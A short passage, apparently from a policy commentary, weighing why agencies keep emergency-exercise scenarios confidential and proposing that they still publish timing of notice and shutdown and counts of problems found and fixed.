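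Agencies have reasons to keep exercise details private. Attackers could learn from a scenario, and companies may speak less freely if they expect their mistakes to be published. Axios notes that organizers normally keep scenarios confidential. But an agency could withhold the scenario and still publish how long notice and shutdown took, how many problems it found, and how many it had fixed six months later.
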